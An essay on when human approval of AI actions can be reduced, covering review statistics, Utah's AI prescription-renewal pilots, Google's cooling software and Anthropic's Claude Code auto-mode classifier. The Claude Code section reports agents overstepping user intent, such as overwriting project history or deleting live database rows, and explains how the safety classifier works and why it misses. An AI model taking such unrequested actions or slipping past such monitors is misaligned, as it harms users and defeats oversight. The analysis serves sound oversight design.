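| Approve every item | Decide on each proposal before it takes effect | Approvers catch enough seeded errors to justify the halts | Does not apply |
| Approve exceptions | Decide only on proposals that fail set rules | Under full approval, the rules would have released almost no serious errors | A serious error among the released items |
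| Release automatically, with sampled review | Check a random sample afterwards | A long clean record, and errors that people can still put right when they find them late | A serious error, or more minor ones than chance explains |
| Act first, with a right to undo | Step in when something looks wrong | Tests in which people noticed a bad action and reversed it in time | A reversal that failed or came too late |

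The move to approving only exceptions is the easiest to test. While the clinician still approves every renewal, software can record which ones the proposed rules would have released, without showing the clinician the results. Some hospital laboratories tested their release software similarly. If the rules would have released a wrong dose, the clinic finds out before any patient is at risk.

Sampled review mainly protects later patients, because any wrong prescription it finds has already gone out. It can also miss rare errors for a long time. Suppose the clinic releases 10,000 renewals a year, ten of them contain a serious error, and reviewers check a random 10%. The chance that the sample includes none of the ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If reviewers notice only 60% of the errors they see, the chance of finding none rises to 54%. The clinic therefore also needs reports from pharmacists, patients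 and hospitals.

For minor errors, the clinic can set a limit in advance. If 2% of renewals normally contain a minor error, a monthly sample of 100 will include six or more such renewals in fewer than one month out of fifty. Finding six would therefore be a reasonable trigger for returning to full approval while someone looks for the cause.

A right to undo is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. The plant could test this by entering a harmless wrong setting for the office heating and timing how long it takes anyone to correct it. The checkpoint for prescriptions should never be relaxed to this level.

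### What a clean record proves

Suppose reviewers examine 250 proposals and find no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run of *n* proposals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run one time in twenty is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit for 250 proposals is about 1.2%. The true rate may be zero, but the record is also consistent with a rate of 1.2%, which would mean about 120 serious errors a year in 10,000 items.

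| Reviewed items with no serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Errors a year at 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These limits assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice 60%, the true error rate after a clean run of 250 could still be as high as 2%, or 200 errors a year. If they notice only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, it could be almost 9%. An organisation therefore has to measure its reviewers' catch rate before it can use the review record to justify less review.

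The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. The plant agent makes six proposals a night, so 250 proposals come from about 42 nights. If a faulty sensor spoils a whole night's proposals at once, the plant has only 42 clean observations, and up to 7% of nights could still be bad.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. An agent with an error rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of handling 250 cases in a row without an error. If its owner starts a new attempt after every failure and fixes nothing, the chance of at least one clean attempt in ten is 40%. The failed attempts have to stay in the record unless the owner has found and removed the cause.

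### When the count starts again

A clean record applies only to future items that resemble the past ones. A new model may fail on cases that the old one handled well, even if it is better on average. Anthropic reports that after it strengthened the classifier that checks commands in Claude Code, the classifier caught about half of the test attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

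A change in the patients matters just as much. Suppose only 12 of the clinic's 250 clean renewals were for people who had recently left hospital. Those 12 results are compatible with an error rate of 22% in that group, so if the clinic then takes on many such patients, it has almost no evidence about them. Similarly, 250 sound feed proposals from months when the heat exchanger was clean are poor evidence about an agent's judgement when the exchanger is clogged.

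Restarting the count can cause a long delay. At 40 renewals a night, the clinic needs seven working nights to reach 250, 15 weeks to reach 3,000, and about three years to reach 30,000. A clinic whose supplier replaces the model every few months will never reach 30,000 with one version. It can ask the supplier to keep the version fixed. It can also run old requests through a new model and have a clinician read only the answers that differ. This comparison is quick, but it tests only the kinds of case the clinic has already seen, so the new model still needs a period of full approval. A change to the agent's instructions or data sources also requires that period, but a new font on the approval screen doesn't.

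### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a staged relaxation of human approval on real patients. The company Doctronic runs an AI system there that renews prescriptions online. A patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their medicine, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled drug.

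The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would review prescription renewals before they reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system would issue renewals itself, and physicians would review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians would check 5–10% of renewals a month.

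The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before the system can act alone for that group, and the office must approve the change. This is an improvement because the list contains about 190 drugs, so 250 prescriptions in total would have averaged fewer than two per drug. But a group can still contain both a common drug and one that is rarely renewed. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

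Physicians were still approving every prescription renewal about seven months after the programme's launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In January, Fortune (2026) had described the programme as the first in the US to give an AI clinical authority without human oversight. The first term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has made the new decision required to continue the programme.

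In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). A second physician then reviewed these cases, and at least one physician agreed with the system in 97% of all recommended renewals. The second physician apparently saw only the disagreements, so this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

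A disagreement isn't necessarily a serious error. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, about three months after the launch, Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements as minor to moderate at most, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But the reviewers work with Doctronic and the sample is small. The state has started an independent evaluation. In the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Healthcare AI*, the state also told the licensing board that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. That is encouraging if the reviewers are careful, but reviewers who approve everything would also agree with the system as often as with each other.

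Doctronic's original agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Doctronic's 91% would meet neither threshold. Legion could pass the first stage with at most four disagreements in 250, but even that result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of 3.6%.

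In a pilot that began in October, Nolla Health's system writes new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, review those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then review at least 10% a month. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be 3%. That rate is easier to accept for creams and gels, whose side effects are mostly redness or peeling, than for blood-pressure tablets.

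The acne pilot's rules also specify when full review must resume. A severe adverse event or critical system failure must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and under Utah Office of AI Policy guidance, physicians then review every case again. Doctronic's original agreement allows the state to end the programme at any time but names no event that automatically restores full review. A clinic that copies the Utah phases should copy the acne pilot's newer rule.

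### Google's data-centre cooling

Google took a similar step years earlier with the cooling of its data centres. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that machine-learning software had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The software recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. DeepMind said in August 2018 that the operators had found this took too much effort, so Google let the software control the cooling directly. Every five minutes the software read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible settings and chose those that should use the least energy within safety limits. Operators would have had to make 288 decisions a day to approve every choice.

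Other safeguards replaced the operators' decisions. The software discarded actions when it was too uncertain of their effects, and the data centre's own control system checked each instruction against limits that operators had set. Operators could return to ordinary automatic control at any time. Google also kept the software within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some possible savings. Average savings under direct control still rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

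Cooling suits this arrangement because sensors reveal a bad setting quickly and the ordinary controls can take over. In a batch reactor, even a brief error can spoil a batch. The savings from the arrangement are also not evidence that it is safe. A plant that wants to follow Google's example would need to know how often operators had rejected a recommendation and why, but DeepMind's announcement did not include a count of rejections.

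### A classifier in place of human prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. With this default, users no longer approve each command. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually tries another approach. Enterprise customers got more time to decide.

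Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to block an agent's actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reviews what was flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the slower check cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

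In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. For consequential actions, a company could instead send everything the cautious filter flags to a person. This would miss fewer dangers but create about 85 needless requests per 1,000 ordinary actions.

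Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

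We can't tell from these percentages how often either arrangement causes harm, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each group. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 classifier sessions. About six manual sessions and seven classifier sessions would then be harmful, so the classifier would look slightly worse overall. If the systems flagged both kinds at the same rate, the classifier would have a real advantage for this group of users.

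The users had also chosen their own settings, and some choose manual approval when the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes turning the classifier off and checking each action by hand when working on production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Choices like this would make manual sessions look worse even if the reviews were good. There is also a bias against the classifier, because Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with it than under the old default, so a classifier session may contain more actions and more chances to do harm.

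"Manual approval" also doesn't necessarily mean that anyone read the commands. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. The comparison is therefore with approval as people actually practise it, which makes it relevant to a company only if its engineers click through prompts without reading them. A stronger test would randomly assign new users to one arrangement and count serious harm across all their sessions.

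Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Vorwerck reports that engineers at two customers, Nuro and Garner Health, also keep control of messages or code reviews that go to other people, because these represent the sender.

### Ritual or responsibility

People who regard high-volume approval as a ritual can cite the 97% approval rate and the dangerous commands that testers missed. They can also argue that the ritual does harm, because a signature makes an action look safer than it is and the person who signed may be blamed for an error they had no time to find. Patients also wait longer for medicine. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medicines. That is the company's estimate, and three months into the pilot Utah had no robust evidence of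 benefits.

Doctors' organisations answer that renewing a prescription is a medical decision. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argues that each renewal requires reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians objects to renewals unless a physician reviews them and is accountable for them at the time of the decision. This argument is strongest when the physician actually reassesses the patient. A clinician who spends thirty seconds on a renewal does little of the reassessment the board describes, but can still refuse to sign, and the patient knows whom to ask.

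Utah is trying to keep accountability for prescription renewals without requiring a physician to review each one. Every renewal carries a physician's name, even in the phases where nobody reads it before it goes out. Patients can still sue, and the state requires the companies to have insurance or cover claims themselves. But under Doctronic's original agreement, the state's licensing division will not take certain disciplinary action against clinicians whose only role is to be the named prescriber. An injured patient may get compensation, but the named physician can't explain a decision they never saw. Where the law requires a person to decide, a perfect record doesn't remove that duty, so Utah had to suspend enforcement of the requirement before the pilot could start.

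Rare catastrophes are another reason to keep a checkpoint that almost never changes anything. Suppose one plant proposal in 10,000 would cause a €5 million accident, and the supervisor would catch half of these. Each halt then saves €250 on average and costs €135, as in the earlier example. At six proposals a night, the supervisor would prevent an accident about once in nine years, and for most of that time the log would look the same as if the supervisor were approving proposals without checking them.

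The plant couldn't justify removing the checkpoint by counting clean proposals either. Showing that fewer than one proposal in 10,000 is this dangerous would take about 30,000 clean reviews, or nearly 14 years. The plant would need other evidence, such as evidence that a limit outside the agent makes the accident physically impossible.

The halt saves more than it costs only if the supervisor catches more than 27% of these proposals, which is harder after years without seeing one. If seeded errors show a lower catch rate, the plant should improve the review or forbid the action, because removing the checkpoint would leave an expected loss of €500 on every proposal.
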